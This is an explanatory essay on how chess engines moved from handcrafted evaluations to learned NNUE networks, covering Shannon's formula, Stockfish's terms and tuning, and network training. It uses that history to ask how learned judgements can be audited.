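# What the switch from handcrafted to learned chess evaluation teaches about auditing learned values

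## What is a chess evaluation, and why does its history matter for auditing AI?

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves using two main parts, a search and an evaluation. The search looks ahead through possible moves, and the evaluation gives each position the search reaches a number for how good it is for one side. For about seventy years, people wrote evaluations by hand, using ideas familiar to any club player, such as how many pieces each side has, how freely they move and how safe the king is. Between 2017 and 2023, neural networks replaced these handwritten evaluations in the strongest engines. A neural network is a large formula whose numerical settings, called weights, are set by a training process. Its makers can train a good one without being able to explain what the weights mean.

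The engines became much stronger, but whether people can still inspect and correct their judgement is a separate question. It matters outside chess because AI developers also rely on learned judgements. Many train their systems with a reward model, a network that scores the system's outputs and is usually trained on human or AI judgements. In chess, engineers replaced a readable judgement with a learned one and kept a public record of the change.

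### Evaluation and search

The mathematician Claude Shannon set out the basic design in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A machine searches ahead, stops at positions where nobody has won yet, and estimates who stands better. This approximate evaluation would be unnecessary if the machine could follow every line of play to the end of the game and work backwards from the results to the best first move, but there are too many lines. A typical position has about 30 legal moves and a typical game lasts about 40 moves, which by Shannon's count makes some 10^120 lines of play from the starting position. A machine that checked one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move.

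Shannon's example of such an estimate is a sum, which in a shorter notation reads:

f = 9q + 5r + 3(b + n) + p − 0.5w + 0.1m

Each letter stands for White's count minus Black's. The letters q, r, b, n and p refer to queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns; w refers to structural weaknesses (doubled, backward and isolated pawns); and m refers to legal moves. The full formula also gives the king a value of 200, so that losing it outweighs everything else. Suppose White is a pawn ahead but has one more doubled pawn than Black and ten fewer legal moves. The sum is 1 − 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, half a pawn in Black's favour. Chess programmers call each named part of such a sum a term. An evaluation made of chess concepts that people wrote as code is called a handcrafted evaluation. Stockfish, the engine at the centre of this history, calls it the classical evaluation. Shannon offered the weights 0.5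 and 0.1 as rough guesses, and thought that probably every chess principle has counterexamples.

The search then computes this number for many positions. Shannon drew a small example in which White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, giving nine positions to evaluate. Black will pick the reply with the lowest number, so each White move is worth only the minimum over its three replies. These minima are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. Minimax search repeats this alternation of maximum and minimum to whatever depth time allows. Modern engines add many shortcuts to skip unpromising moves.

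Neither evaluation nor search works alone. Halfway through an exchange of queens, Shannon's formula puts White nine points ahead, although Black recaptures on the next move. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) gives a subtler case, the "Greek gift". Material is level and White seems to have at most a little more space, but White can give up a bishop beside the black king and then either force checkmate or win material. Only a search finds this. But search can look only a limited number of moves ahead. In a 2008 game against the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, the engine Rybka was ahead on material in a position so blocked that the extra material was useless. Rybka could calculate far more than Nakamura, but it used that calculation to hold on to an advantage that existed only in its evaluation. It avoided a draw by repetition, eventually made a bad move, and lost.

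An engine must also divide its time between search and evaluation. A more accurate evaluation that takes longer to compute leaves time to search fewer positions. Speed matters a great deal. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second.

The score a user sees, say +1.30, is the evaluation of the position at the end of the best line the search found. Engines traditionally express it in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), so +1.00 once meant an advantage worth one extra pawn. Neural networks loosened this tie to material. Since Stockfish 15.1, released in December 2022, +1.00 has meant a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. According to the Stockfish developers' FAQ, 0.00 means equal chances of winning and losing and, at Stockfish's level of play, an almost certain draw. The developers fitted the scale to games Stockfish played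 against itself at one time limit, so it is a poor guide to games between amateurs.

### Measuring strength

Elo is a rating scale, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, on which the difference between two players predicts their average score against each other. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If the players have ratings R(A) and R(B), then A's expected score, as Milvang (2024) gives it in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, is

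E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

A player's expected score is 0.5 against an opponent with an equal rating and 0.76 against one rated 200 points lower. The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, also gives 0.76 for a 200-point lead.

Engine developers mostly use the formula in reverse, to calculate a rating difference from a match result. In the summer of 2020, Stockfish's developers played 60,000 fast games between a version of the engine with a neural network and one with the handcrafted evaluation. The network version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264. Its average score was (24,193 + ½ × 27,264) / 60,000 = 0.6304, which gives it a rating advantage of 400 × log10(0.6304/0.3696), or about 93 Elo.

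An Elo difference depends on the conditions of measurement, including the time limits and starting positions. Draws make it smaller. In an example from the developers' FAQ, 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing victory but works out at only about 60 points. Differences of a few points take tens of thousands of games to establish, so the Stockfish project uses Fishtest, a system that plays thousands of games on volunteers' computers to accept or reject changes to the engine. This is an outcome test, meaning a check that judges a change by results without looking inside the evaluation.

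### From Shannon's formula to Stockfish 19

Handcrafted evaluations were standard in chess engines for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 using features that people had designed, weights they had tuned, and a very fast search. Stockfish also began with a handcrafted evaluation. According to its *About* page, the programmer Marco Costalba created Stockfish 1.0 in November 2008 from the code of Glaurung, an open-source engine. A community of volunteers now maintains Stockfish.

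In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a program given the rules of chess and no other chess knowledge (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It played against itself and trained a network to predict the game's result from the position, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. This is a learned evaluation, because a network computes the number and the network's weights come from training. In 100 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none, a difference of about 100 Elo by the formula above. It examined about 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

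AlphaZero ran on specialised processors that few people owned, and the handcrafted engines were still improving. Stockfish 11, the last release before the switch, was 150 Elo stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. The change on ordinary computers came from an idea in shogi, or Japanese chess. *EUNN* (Nasu, 2018) described a network that was small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor and recomputed only part of its sums after each move. Nasu sized it so that a shogi program could examine about as many positions per second as it had with the simpler formulas then in use. This type of network is called NNUE, the reversed initials of "efficiently updatable neural network".

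On 6 August 2020 the Stockfish developers added an NNUE evaluation to their engine and reported that it was more than 80 Elo stronger than the handcrafted one that day. Users first had to turn it on, but Stockfish 12, the first release to include it, used it by default. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the new version gained about 130 points over Stockfish 11, which corresponds to an expected score of 68%. That gain is for the whole engine, and the developers had also retuned its other parts around the network.

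The handcrafted code stayed in the program for almost three more years. The development record suggests that it was removed in July 2023. Soszynski, in the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation*, dated the change to 11 July, and developers tidied up after it two days later in a commit (a logged change to the code) listed in NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023). Stockfish 16, released on 30 June, therefore still had the handcrafted evaluation, and Stockfish 16.1 was the first release without it. However, the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish* page attributes the removal to Stockfish 16, and a passage from Stockfish's own wiki, which a user copied into the Lichess thread *SF wiki exploration*, dates it to August. Development of the network has continued since. Stockfish 19, which NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates to 5 September 2026, gained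 up to 44 Elo over Stockfish 18 in the developers' tests.

### What auditing involves

Auditing here means finding out what a system's judgements depend on, and whether that is what its makers intended. Knowing that a system performs well is no substitute for auditing it, and neither is watching it perform. In 1997, Kasparov's team tried to work out from Deep Blue's moves how it had chosen them. Klein recounts that they puzzled over a strange rook move in the first game and concluded that the machine must have calculated a checkmate twenty or more moves ahead. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's developers, later attributed the move to a bug.

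An auditor can do more with access to an evaluation's internals. The work consists of five operations, and Shannon's formula is small enough to try them on.

1. Reading why a score is what it is. The −0.5 in the example above consists of +1 for the extra pawn, −0.5 for the doubled pawn and −1.0 for the missing moves. Anyone can see that mobility tipped it.

2. Changing one part alone. If a programmer halves the coefficient for mobility, the same position scores 0.0, and the other terms stay exactly as they were. Shannon pointed out that a few such adjustments would change the machine's style of play.

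3. Predicting failures. The formula as printed has no term for a passed pawn, one that no enemy pawn can stop on its way to becoming a queen. (Shannon's appendix lists passed pawns among the things to add.) So a reader can predict, before the machine has played a single game, that it will undervalue a passed pawn whenever promotion lies too far ahead for the search to see.

4. Correcting a fault. Here the programmer writes the missing term and gives it a weight. That requires somebody who can state the fault, and chess knowledge does not always come in that form. Klein passes on a story from Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, the author of the engine Shredder, who asked a strong player what was wrong with certain bad moves his program made. The player could only answer that one doesn't play like that.

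5. Checking the correction. The fault should be gone and nothing else should have broken. Reading the code cannot settle this even for a handcrafted evaluation, since a new term changes the choice of move in countless positions that its author never thought about. Chess programmers settle it by playing games.

A readable evaluation made the first three operations easy and gave auditors an obvious place to start the fourth, but it never made auditing complete, because the fifth still required outcome tests. Auditors can run the same tests on a network as on a formula, so any loss from the switch should mainly affect the other four operations.

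Chess is a good place to look for that loss. The rules and the aim of winning stayed the same throughout. From August 2020 to July 2023, one engine, Stockfish, included both kinds of evaluation and used them with the same search. For much of that time, users could switch between them and compare their scores on the same position. The record is also public and very large. Developers explain their changes in the commit log and attach the test results. The encyclopedia article *Stockfish (chess)* reports that Fishtest, the engine's testing framework, had played over 10 billion games by June 2026.

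The comparison is flawed, though, because the handcrafted code survived those years "in frozen form", according to the commit message in NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation*, while the network kept improving. The Stockfish wiki passage on Lichess puts the final gap at about 250 Elo, but this compares a network that had three more years of work with a formula unchanged since 2020.

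## What could developers see and change in a handcrafted evaluation?

Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation was a much larger version of Shannon's sum. The 2022 version of the code contains hundreds of numbers, such as a bonus for a rook on an open file or a penalty for a trapped rook, and most have a name or a comment in ordinary chess language. A developer could find a number, change it and test the result. The evaluation as a whole was harder to understand, because the numbers affected one another and many came from automatic tuning.

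### A sum with two columns

Where Shannon gave each term one value, Stockfish gave it two, one for the middlegame and one for the endgame. A sheltered king matters a great deal while the queens are on the board and much less once most pieces have gone. The engine added up both columns and blended the totals according to how many pieces remained. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Tapered Eval* gives the formula from an older engine, Fruit, and notes that Stockfish's is similar:

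E = (M × (256 − p) + G × p) / 256

M is the total of the middlegame values and G the total of the endgame values, both counted as White's minus Black's. The phase, p, runs from 0 with all the pieces on the board to 256 with only kings and pawns left. Fruit calculates p by giving each knight and bishop 1 point, each rook 2 and each queen 4, for a total of 24 at the start of the game. If both queens and one rook on each side are gone, half the points are gone and p is 128. Stockfish used the value of the remaining pieces instead. As Eelco de Groot explains in *SF' MidgameLimit & EndgameLimit*, it counted only the middlegame values above an upper limit, only the endgame values below a lower limit, and a linear mix of the two in between.

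A small example shows what the blend does. It uses two entries from Stockfish's code and Fruit's rule for the phase. The numbers are in the program's internal units, and everything else in the position is equal.

| | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| White rook on an open file | +49 | +26 |
| White king on a flank without pawns | −19 | −97 |
| Total | +30 | −71 |

With all the pieces on the board, the score is +30, in White's favour. After the exchange of queens and one pair of rooks, it is (30 × 128 − 71 × 128) / 256 = −20.5, in Black's favour, although the remaining rook and the king have not moved. A reader can trace the reversal to the 97. In this evaluation, an exposed king does little harm while all the pieces are on the board, but a king with no pawns near it is badly placed for an endgame.

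The full sum had thirteen top-level terms. *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent* (Pálsson and Björnsson, 2023) describes them, and the details are in the code.

| Term | What it scored |
|---|---|
| Material | The pieces on each side, adjusted for the squares they stand on |
| Imbalance | Particular combinations of pieces, above all a pair of bishops |
| Pawns | Weaknesses such as isolated and doubled pawns |
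| Knights | Good posts, such as a protected square that enemy pawns cannot attack |
| Bishops | Good posts, less a penalty for own pawns on squares of the bishop's colour |
| Rooks | Open files, less a penalty for a rook hemmed in by its own king |
| Queens | A penalty for a queen exposed to a pin or a discovered attack |
| Mobility | How many useful squares each piece can reach |
| King safety | The king's pawn shelter and the attack against it |
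| Threats | Attacks on poorly defended pieces |
| Passed pawns | How far they have advanced and whether the way ahead is clear |
| Space | Safe central squares on a side's own half of the board |
| Winnable | A correction for how hard an advantage is to convert into a win |

### Inside king danger

Most of these terms were themselves sums. The largest part of king safety was king danger, an estimate of how serious the enemy's attack was. The 2022 code computes it as shown below. The right-hand column gives the approximate Elo value that developers wrote beside most of the parts.

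| Part of king danger | Contribution | Elo worth |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the enemy can safely give | 650 to 1,886, by type of piece and number of checks | none noted |
| Pieces attacking the king's surroundings | their number times their combined weight | 10 |
| Weakly defended squares around the king | 183 each | 15 |
| Checks the enemy can give, but not safely | 148 each | 4 |
| Pieces that block a line of attack on the king | 98 each | 2 |
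| Attacks on squares next to the king | 69 each | 0.5 |
| Attacks on the king's side of the board | ⅜ of the count squared | 0.5 |
| Enemy mobility minus own mobility | the difference | 0.5 |
| The enemy has no queen | −873 | 24 |
| A knight helps to guard a square next to the king | −100 | 5 |
| Pawn shelter | −¾ of its score | 8 |
| Defended squares on the king's side of the board | −4 each | 5 |
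| Constant | +37 | 0.5 |

If the total, D, is more than 100, the program subtracts D²/4096 from the middlegame score and D/16 from the endgame score. Because the middlegame formula squares D, each danger adds more to that penalty when other dangers are present. Suppose D is 500 and the enemy gains a safe check with a rook, which adds 1,071 to D. The middlegame penalty rises from 61 to 602, an increase of 541. If D was already 1,500, the same check raises the penalty from 549 to 1,613, an increase of 1,064. This makes sense in chess, since one more attacker is more dangerous to a king already in trouble. But it means that nobody can look up how much a rook check changes the final score, because that depends on the other twelve rows.

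### Reading, editing and measuring

From April 2017, people could use the Stockfish Evaluation Guide, a browser-based copy of the evaluation, to examine a score without reading the source code. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, a user entered a position, saw the score of each main term, and could then trace it through the subterms to individual features. Someone who wondered why Stockfish gave a position a low score could find, say, one weak square beside the king that contributed to it.

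The code behind such a tool is simple enough to use in teaching. Cafiero (2026), in *Chess*, prints the function for the middlegame score, in which nearly every line computes one term for White, swaps the colours, and subtracts the same term for Black. But the terms' familiar names can mislead. Cafiero explains the imbalance term by saying that a bishop attacks squares of only one colour, so it can never check a king on the other colour, whereas Pálsson and Björnsson describe the term as a bonus for holding certain combinations of pieces.

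Developers could trace a fault to particular numbers and change them, as they did in a December 2018 repair to Stockfish. A king, bishop and knight can always force checkmate against a lone king, but only in a corner of the bishop's colour. Stockfish often failed to do it in fast games. protonspring (2018), in *Dev Builds » 20181224-0944*, traced the problem to two tables of numbers. One rewarded driving the lone king towards the right corner, and the other rewarded bringing the two kings together. Moving the kings one step closer earned 20 points, while a step towards the corner usually earned less. So Stockfish brought its king closer, sometimes trapped the lone king in the wrong corner, and drew under the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. The fix raised the numbers in the corner table, and Stockfish then won more often in a couple of test matches from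 random positions of this type.

This correction was close to ideal because the developer could state the fault in a sentence, identify its cause and predict the effect of the new numbers. It was also unusually easy, because Stockfish evaluated this ending with a separate function, without the thirteen general terms. Changing the corner table could not alter the evaluation of any position with other pieces on the board.

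Edits to the general terms were less self-contained. King danger once included a small reduction for a bishop that helped the king guard a square. In September 2019 the developer 31m059 tried to increase this reduction, but every version lost strength in testing (31m059, 2019, *Dev Builds » 20191123-2334*). Another developer, Michael Chaly, then introduced a broader term that counted all the defended squares on the king's side of the board. With that term in place, 31m059 deleted the bishop rule. In the longer of two tests, the engine without the rule won 24,658 games, lost 24,743 and drew 102,706, a difference of about a fifth of an Elo point. Developers called this a simplification, and it kept the code readable by removing a rule that no longer added strength.

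*Elo Worth in King Danger* (FauziAkram, 2020) added the Elo figures in the table a year later, as a guide to further simplifications, tuning and new ideas. The commit message does not include the measurement method, though the usual one would be to remove a part and play a match against the full version. Subtracting 873 when the enemy had no queen was worth about 24 Elo, while several other parts were worth half an Elo point each and were obvious candidates for deletion.

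But such a figure applies only to one version of the program, since a change elsewhere can make a rule worthless, as happened with the bishop rule. For the same reason, developers could not add up the figures to find what king danger as a whole was worth. When two parts overlap, each may look dispensable while the other is there.

### Deep Blue's rooks and Rybka's relatives

Stockfish's developers inherited this way of working. Deep Blue's team had built its chess chips so that software could adjust the weight of each positional feature separately. Hsu (1999) explains in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that an opponent like Kasparov would find weaknesses during a match, and the team had to be able to respond before the next game. They did change weights between games in 1997. Hsu also liked that the design didn't require him to play chess well, because he only had to know whether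 a feature mattered and could leave its value to be set later.

One such feature was the "potentially open file". Ordinary engines rewarded a rook for standing on a file without pawns. Deep Blue also rewarded a rook on a file that might open later, after a pawn exchange. Klein recounts from Hsu's memoir that this feature led Deep Blue to place its rooks ideally in one position of the Kasparov match. The feature encoded a chess player's advice to put rooks where a file is going to open, and Deep Blue's makers could recognise its effect on the board.

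Named features also let outsiders compare engines. In 2011 the International Computer Games Association was investigating whether Rybka was an original program or derived from Fruit. *Quantifying evaluation features* (Watkins, 2011) compared the evaluations of Fruit 2.1, two versions of Rybka and six other engines. For each feature, a pair of engines scored 1 if they treated it in practically the same way, 0 if one of them lacked it, and something in between for a partial match. Their overlap was twice their total score divided by their combined number of features. Fruit and Rybka 1.0 Beta overlapped by 74.4%, while the other pairs averaged 31.3%, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points.

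The entry for trapped bishops is typical. Fruit and Rybka penalised the same three arrangements of bishop and pawn. Of the six other engines, five recognised only one arrangement and the sixth had no such rule. Watkins scored Fruit and Rybka 0.7 on this entry because Fruit halved the penalty for one arrangement and Rybka did not.

Watkins acknowledged that partial credit was the most subjective part of the method. The comparison also left out the numerical weights, which some people might consider the more original part of an evaluation, and it did not establish how much overlap amounts to copying. Still, the gap between 74% and 31% is too large for small scoring decisions to explain. An investigator could make this comparison only because each program's evaluation was divided into parts that corresponded to ideas in chess.

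### Letting a program choose the numbers

Developers chose the terms in the evaluation, but they increasingly let an algorithm set the values. One popular method came from Peter Österlund, who wrote the engine Texel, and is based on the principle that a good evaluation should predict who wins. *Texel's Tuning Method*, a page on the Chessprogramming wiki, reprints his 2014 forum posts about it.

Österlund took 64,000 fast games between versions of his engine and extracted about 8.8 million positions. For each position he recorded the result of the game, R, as 1 for a White win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a Black win. He also recorded the engine's score, q, in centipawns, after a brief search to resolve any captures in progress. A curve with the same shape as the Elo formula turns that score into an expected result:

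P(q) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Kq/400))

The tuner then minimises the average squared error over all N positions:

E = (1/N) × Σ (R − P(q))²

K sets how strongly the score affects the predicted result. Österlund chose 1.13, the value that best fitted his existing evaluation, and then kept it fixed. At that setting, a score of +100 predicts a result of 0.66 for White. The squared error is 0.12 if White won and 0.43 if Black won. The tuner raises one parameter by 1 and keeps the change if the average error falls. Otherwise it tries lowering the parameter by 1. It goes through all the parameters repeatedly until no single step reduces the average error.

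Tuning about 400 parameters usually took less than six hours on a 16-core computer. Österlund guessed that CLOP, a tuner that learns by playing new games, would have needed at least ten years. A series of tuning runs made Texel 99.6 Elo stronger, though he said its evaluation may have been particularly bad to begin with.

This kind of fit predates Texel. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Automated Tuning*, Michael Buro worked it out for Othello in 1995, and several chess programmers used or proposed it before 2014. They all still needed matches. Álvaro Begué, whose outline of the method petero2 quotes in *The texel evaluation function optimization algorithm*, added that he would of course play many games afterwards to check that the new weights were better.

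In May 2014 Gary Linscott, one of Stockfish's developers, announced that the project was switching from CLOP to SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation). The SPSA tuner shifts all the chosen parameters at once, each by a small amount in a random direction, and makes a second version with every shift reversed. The two versions play each other, and the tuner moves the parameters slightly towards the winner's values. A single result gives almost no information about any one parameter, but over thousands of rounds the helpful shifts accumulate and the irrelevant ones tend to cancel out.

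Both methods keep the terms and their names. Neither has any way of checking that a number still measures what its name suggests.

### What the numbers meant

Österlund found several values in his tuned evaluation that no chess player would have written. A white queen on b7 in the middlegame carried a penalty of 128 centipawns, more than a pawn, though there is nothing wrong with the square itself. He suspected that queens usually get there early in the game by taking the "poisoned pawn", a well-known bait, and that the opponent is about to win a pawn back. If so, the penalty reflected a typical sequence of moves and would be wrong for any queen that reached b7 for another reason. A white king on b8, deep in enemy territory, received a bonus of 200 centipawns in the middlegame. A bonus for winning a pawn race, meant for cases where only one side can get a new queen, was just 157.

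From the start, Österlund worried that Texel's tuning method might reward features that go together with winning but don't cause it. The method also learns from the engine's own mistakes. In his example, an engine that cannot win the ending with bishop and knight draws every game that reaches it, so the tuner learns to score a winning position as a draw. The choice of training positions matters too. Texel's largest single gain, 39.4 Elo, came after Österlund put back positions he had removed as too noisy, and the Zurichess wiki's *Choosing positions for Texel's Tuning Method* describes which positions work best as an open question.

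Because the code was readable, Österlund could see the −128 and the square it belonged to, suggest a cause, and propose a specific rule about poisoned pawns as a remedy. But he had not investigated the cause, and he could not confirm his guess from the number alone.

Stockfish's code is easy to misread one line at a time. In the sum for pieces attacking the king's surroundings, a knight has a weight of 76, a bishop 46, a rook 45 and a queen 14. The queen's weight is low because other parts of the king danger calculation also count its power. A safe queen check adds 730 or more points, and the total drops by 873 when there is no queen. A reader who saw only the weights would conclude that a knight near the king is five times as dangerous as a queen.

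Some terms also affected others. Mobility had its own row among the thirteen, but the difference in mobility also entered the king danger total, which the program squared. So a developer who changed a mobility bonus also changed king safety. The winnable term took the running total of the other terms as an input and could shrink the whole endgame score. At the top level, the evaluation looks like a linear combination of its concepts, as Pálsson and Björnsson call it, but that description fits poorly one level down.

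Developers could read each part of Stockfish's handcrafted evaluation, but the way the parts combined could still distort its judgement. Stockfish blended a middlegame score with an endgame score, and until May 2017 king danger counted only in the middlegame score. snicolet (2017), in *Dev Builds » 20170518-0119*, noticed that Stockfish therefore misjudged harmless exchanges on the far side of the board while it was attacking the king. Every exchange moved the phase towards the endgame, so the attack lost part of its value although nothing about it had changed. With a middlegame penalty of 244 and Fruit's phase rule, trading one pair of rooks would remove about 41 points. The fix made king danger count in the endgame score too.

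To save time, the engine left some terms out of the score when one side was far enough ahead. The threshold depended partly on the best score the search had found so far. When the engine printed a breakdown of a position, it reset that best score to zero, so a user could see a different number from the one the engine had used in its search.

Developers could still understand the evaluation. They explained the rook exchange problem, and they could have explained the queen's weight of 14. But to do so they had to reason about the system as well as read the names of its terms.

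A term also didn't have to be true to stay in the program. In 2019, Stockfish's tests showed that the engine played worse when it gave more weight to having a bishop beside the king as a defender, and that this could count for nothing once a broader term was in place. Most players would say that such a bishop helps defend the king, and the tests don't settle whether they are right, because the results concern one line in one program.

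Deep Blue's team sometimes set a value to make the machine play a certain kind of move, rather than to estimate what the move was worth. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin spent a lot of time teaching the machine to use levers, which are pawn advances that challenge the enemy's pawns and open a blocked position. This work led directly to a lever that commentators admired in the second game against Kasparov. Ten years after the match, Benjamin (2007), in *Wolff Morrow*, thought the team had perhaps exaggerated what a lever was worth so that the machine would reliably choose one.

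## How does a learned evaluation arrive at its number?

Like Shannon's formula, Stockfish's network begins by adding up numbers for the pieces on the board. Shannon's formula adds named terms into one total, but the network that Stockfish adopted in August 2020 had 512 unnamed totals, which three small layers of arithmetic turned into one score. People chose the network's structure and inputs, and training set its roughly 10.5 million weights.

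### A king and one other piece

The network's inputs are facts about the position that are either true or false. In the 2020 design, each fact pairs the square of a king with the square of one other piece, for example "my king is on e1 and my knight is on g1". The king can stand on 64 squares. The other piece can also stand on 64 squares and can be of ten kinds: a pawn, knight, bishop, rook or queen of either player. Each king square also has one unused slot, which *Stockfish NNUE*, a page from the Chessprogramming wiki, traces to shogi, where players drop captured pieces back onto the board. The number of inputs is therefore

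64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024

The engine goes through this list twice, once for White's king and once for Black's. At the start of a game, 30 inputs are true each time, one for every piece other than the kings.

Every input has 256 weights. For each king, the engine lines up the weights of all the true inputs and adds them column by column, with a constant for each column, to get 256 sums. So a knight on f3 has 256 weights when its own king is on g1 and a different 256 when the king is on c1, rather than a single value. Chess players would agree that a knight's worth depends on where the kings are, but the handcrafted evaluation could reflect this only where somebody had written a rule for it.

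The 2020 network also inherited from shogi its method of viewing the board from Black's side, which was to rotate it 180 degrees. That suits shogi, whose starting position looks the same from both ends, but in chess it swaps the king's side and the queen's side. After castling short, White's king was on g1 but Black's appeared on b1, so the network had to learn about the same castled position twice. A redesign in May 2021 flipped the board top to bottom instead.

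### One knight move

Suppose White opens the game by moving the knight from g1 to f3. On the list for White's king, "my king on e1, my knight on g1" becomes false and "my king on e1, my knight on f3" becomes true. Two inputs also change on the list for Black's king, where the knight counts as an enemy piece. For each king, the engine subtracts one set of 256 weights and adds another, for a total of 1,024 operations. Adding up the weights for all 30 pieces again for both kings would take 15,360 operations, and multiplying every input by its weights, including the tens of thousands of inputs that are false, would take about 21 million.

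A capture changes three inputs per king, because the captured piece disappears too. When the search takes a move back to try another, the engine reverses the same additions and subtractions. King moves take the most computation. A king's square is part of every input on its own list, so the engine has to add up that king's 256 sums from the beginning.

These savings gave the design its name, "efficiently updatable", and made it practical for an engine that evaluates tens of millions of positions per second. The network was still slower than the handcrafted evaluation. cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* reports that speed fell by about half, from 100 million positions per second to 50 million. The network version still won its 2020 matches.

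### From 512 sums to one score

The rest of the network is tiny by comparison.

| Step | Numbers in | Numbers out | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums for each king | 41,024 per king | 256 per king | 10,502,144, the same for both kings |
| First small layer | 512 | 32 | 16,384 |
| Second small layer | 32 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Output | 32 | 1 | 32 |

Ronald de Man, who ported the network to another engine, describes the arithmetic in *Stockfish NNUE*. The engine lists the 512 sums, starting with those for the player whose turn it is, and clamps each to the range 0 to 127. For each of the 32 numbers in the next layer, it takes a weighted sum of all 512, adds a constant, divides by 64 and clamps the result to the same range. The second small layer computes 32 more numbers from those 32 in the same way. The output is one last weighted sum, which the engine divides by 16. Stockfish then added a small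 bonus for having the move and shrank the score as the game approached a draw under the fifty-move rule.

Without the clamps, the layers would reduce to a single long sum, and every input would have a fixed value that anyone could print in a table. The clamps make the effect of each input depend on the others. Suppose the knight's move to f3 adds 40 to one of the sums. If the sum was 60, its clamped value rises by the full 40. If it was 110, the clamped value rises by only 17, because it stops at 127. If it was −50, the clamped value stays at 0 and the move has no effect through that sum. The handcrafted evaluation also made effects depend on each other when it squared the king danger total, but that was one named total with thirteen rows, while the 2020 network had 576 clamped values between its inputs and its output.

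As cp4space points out, the network's inputs did not show whether a king could still castle or whether a pawn had just moved two squares and could be captured *en passant*. Stockfish relied on its search to handle such details.

### A direct path and eight sub-networks

The first design gave scores that were too close to zero when one side was far ahead in material. To correct this, Tomasz Sobczyk redesigned the network in May 2021, adding a direct path from the inputs to the output (commit message reprinted in Chess Engines Diary, 2021). Besides its weights for the unnamed sums, each input now had piece-square values, which represent how much a given piece is worth on a given square. The engine added these values up and sent the total to the output, bypassing the small layers.

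Before training, the developers set the piece-square values to the material values of the handcrafted evaluation instead of random numbers. This put human chess knowledge directly into the weights, though training could then change them.

Sobczyk also divided the game into eight stages by the number of pieces on the board, including pawns and kings. Each stage had its own piece-square values and its own copy of the small layers, and the engine used only one copy for any position. The Chessprogramming wiki gives the rule for choosing it:

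stage = (number of pieces − 1) / 4, rounded down

The stage is 7 with all 32 pieces on the board and 0 with four or fewer. The handcrafted evaluation handled the same problem by blending gradually between a middlegame column and an endgame column, but the new network switches abruptly. When a capture reduces 29 pieces to 28, a different set of small layers takes over, and nothing in the design forces the two sets to give similar positions similar scores.

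The redesign also added the kings to the pieces in the inputs, for 45,056 inputs per king, and doubled the sums to 512 per king. The new network ran 15–20% slower but gained about 22 Elo in fast games and 6 in slower ones. These tests measured all the changes together, so they don't show how much the direct path contributed.

Four days later, in the commit message in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210522-1909* (2021), another developer, Stéphane Nicolet, suggested interpreting the direct path to the output as a material evaluation and the small layers as a positional evaluation, based on where the pieces stand. When material was equal, his patch lowered the weight of the direct path by about 5% and raised the weight of the small layers by the same amount. The patch passed its tests, which supports the new weights more than it supports the labels. Training used only the error in the combined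 score, so the small layers could also have learned about material.

In August 2021 Sobczyk used another symmetry of chess by making the engine mirror the board whenever a king was on the left half, so that the network's input always placed that king on files e to h. This halved the table of weights, and Sobczyk judged that it kept enough knowledge to play well. He also doubled the sums again, to 1,024 per king, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210815-1005* (2021).

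### What training rewards

To train a network, developers need a very large number of positions and a target for each to serve as the right answer. The trainer computes the network's scores for a batch of positions, measures how far they are from the targets, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. By default, nnue-pytorch, the Stockfish project's training program, repeats this process for 800 rounds of about 100 million positions each, according to the code in *lightning module*.

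The formula for the error is called the loss. Like Texel's tuning method, nnue-pytorch first turns scores into expected results between 0 and 1. For a score s, the expected result is

W(s) = ½ × (1 + σ((s − a)/b) − σ((−s − a)/b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The first σ estimates the chance of winning and the second the chance of losing, so W counts a win as 1 and a draw as ½, as the Elo formula does. The constants a and b set the position and steepness of the curve. The trainer applies such a curve both to the network's score and to the score that a search gave the position, with separate constants for each. It then mixes the search's verdict with the result of the game the position came from, R:

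target = λ × W(search score) + (1 − λ) × R

loss = average of |target − W(network score)|^k

If k is 2, this is squared error, which a forum post titled *TL;DR* describes as the usual choice for chess networks. The trainer lets users change k and penalise scores that are too high more than those that are too low.

The setting λ controls how much the network learns from search scores and how much from game results. At λ = 1 it learns only from search scores, and at λ = 0 only from game results, as Texel's tuner did. Sobczyk trained his August 2021 network with λ = 1 in the first stage and 0.8 in the second. Suppose a search score corresponds to an expected result of 0.66 for White and the game was a draw. With λ = 0.8, the target is 0.8 × 0.66 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.628. If the network predicts 0.70, training lowers its prediction. Had White won, the target would have been 0.728 and training would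 have raised the prediction.

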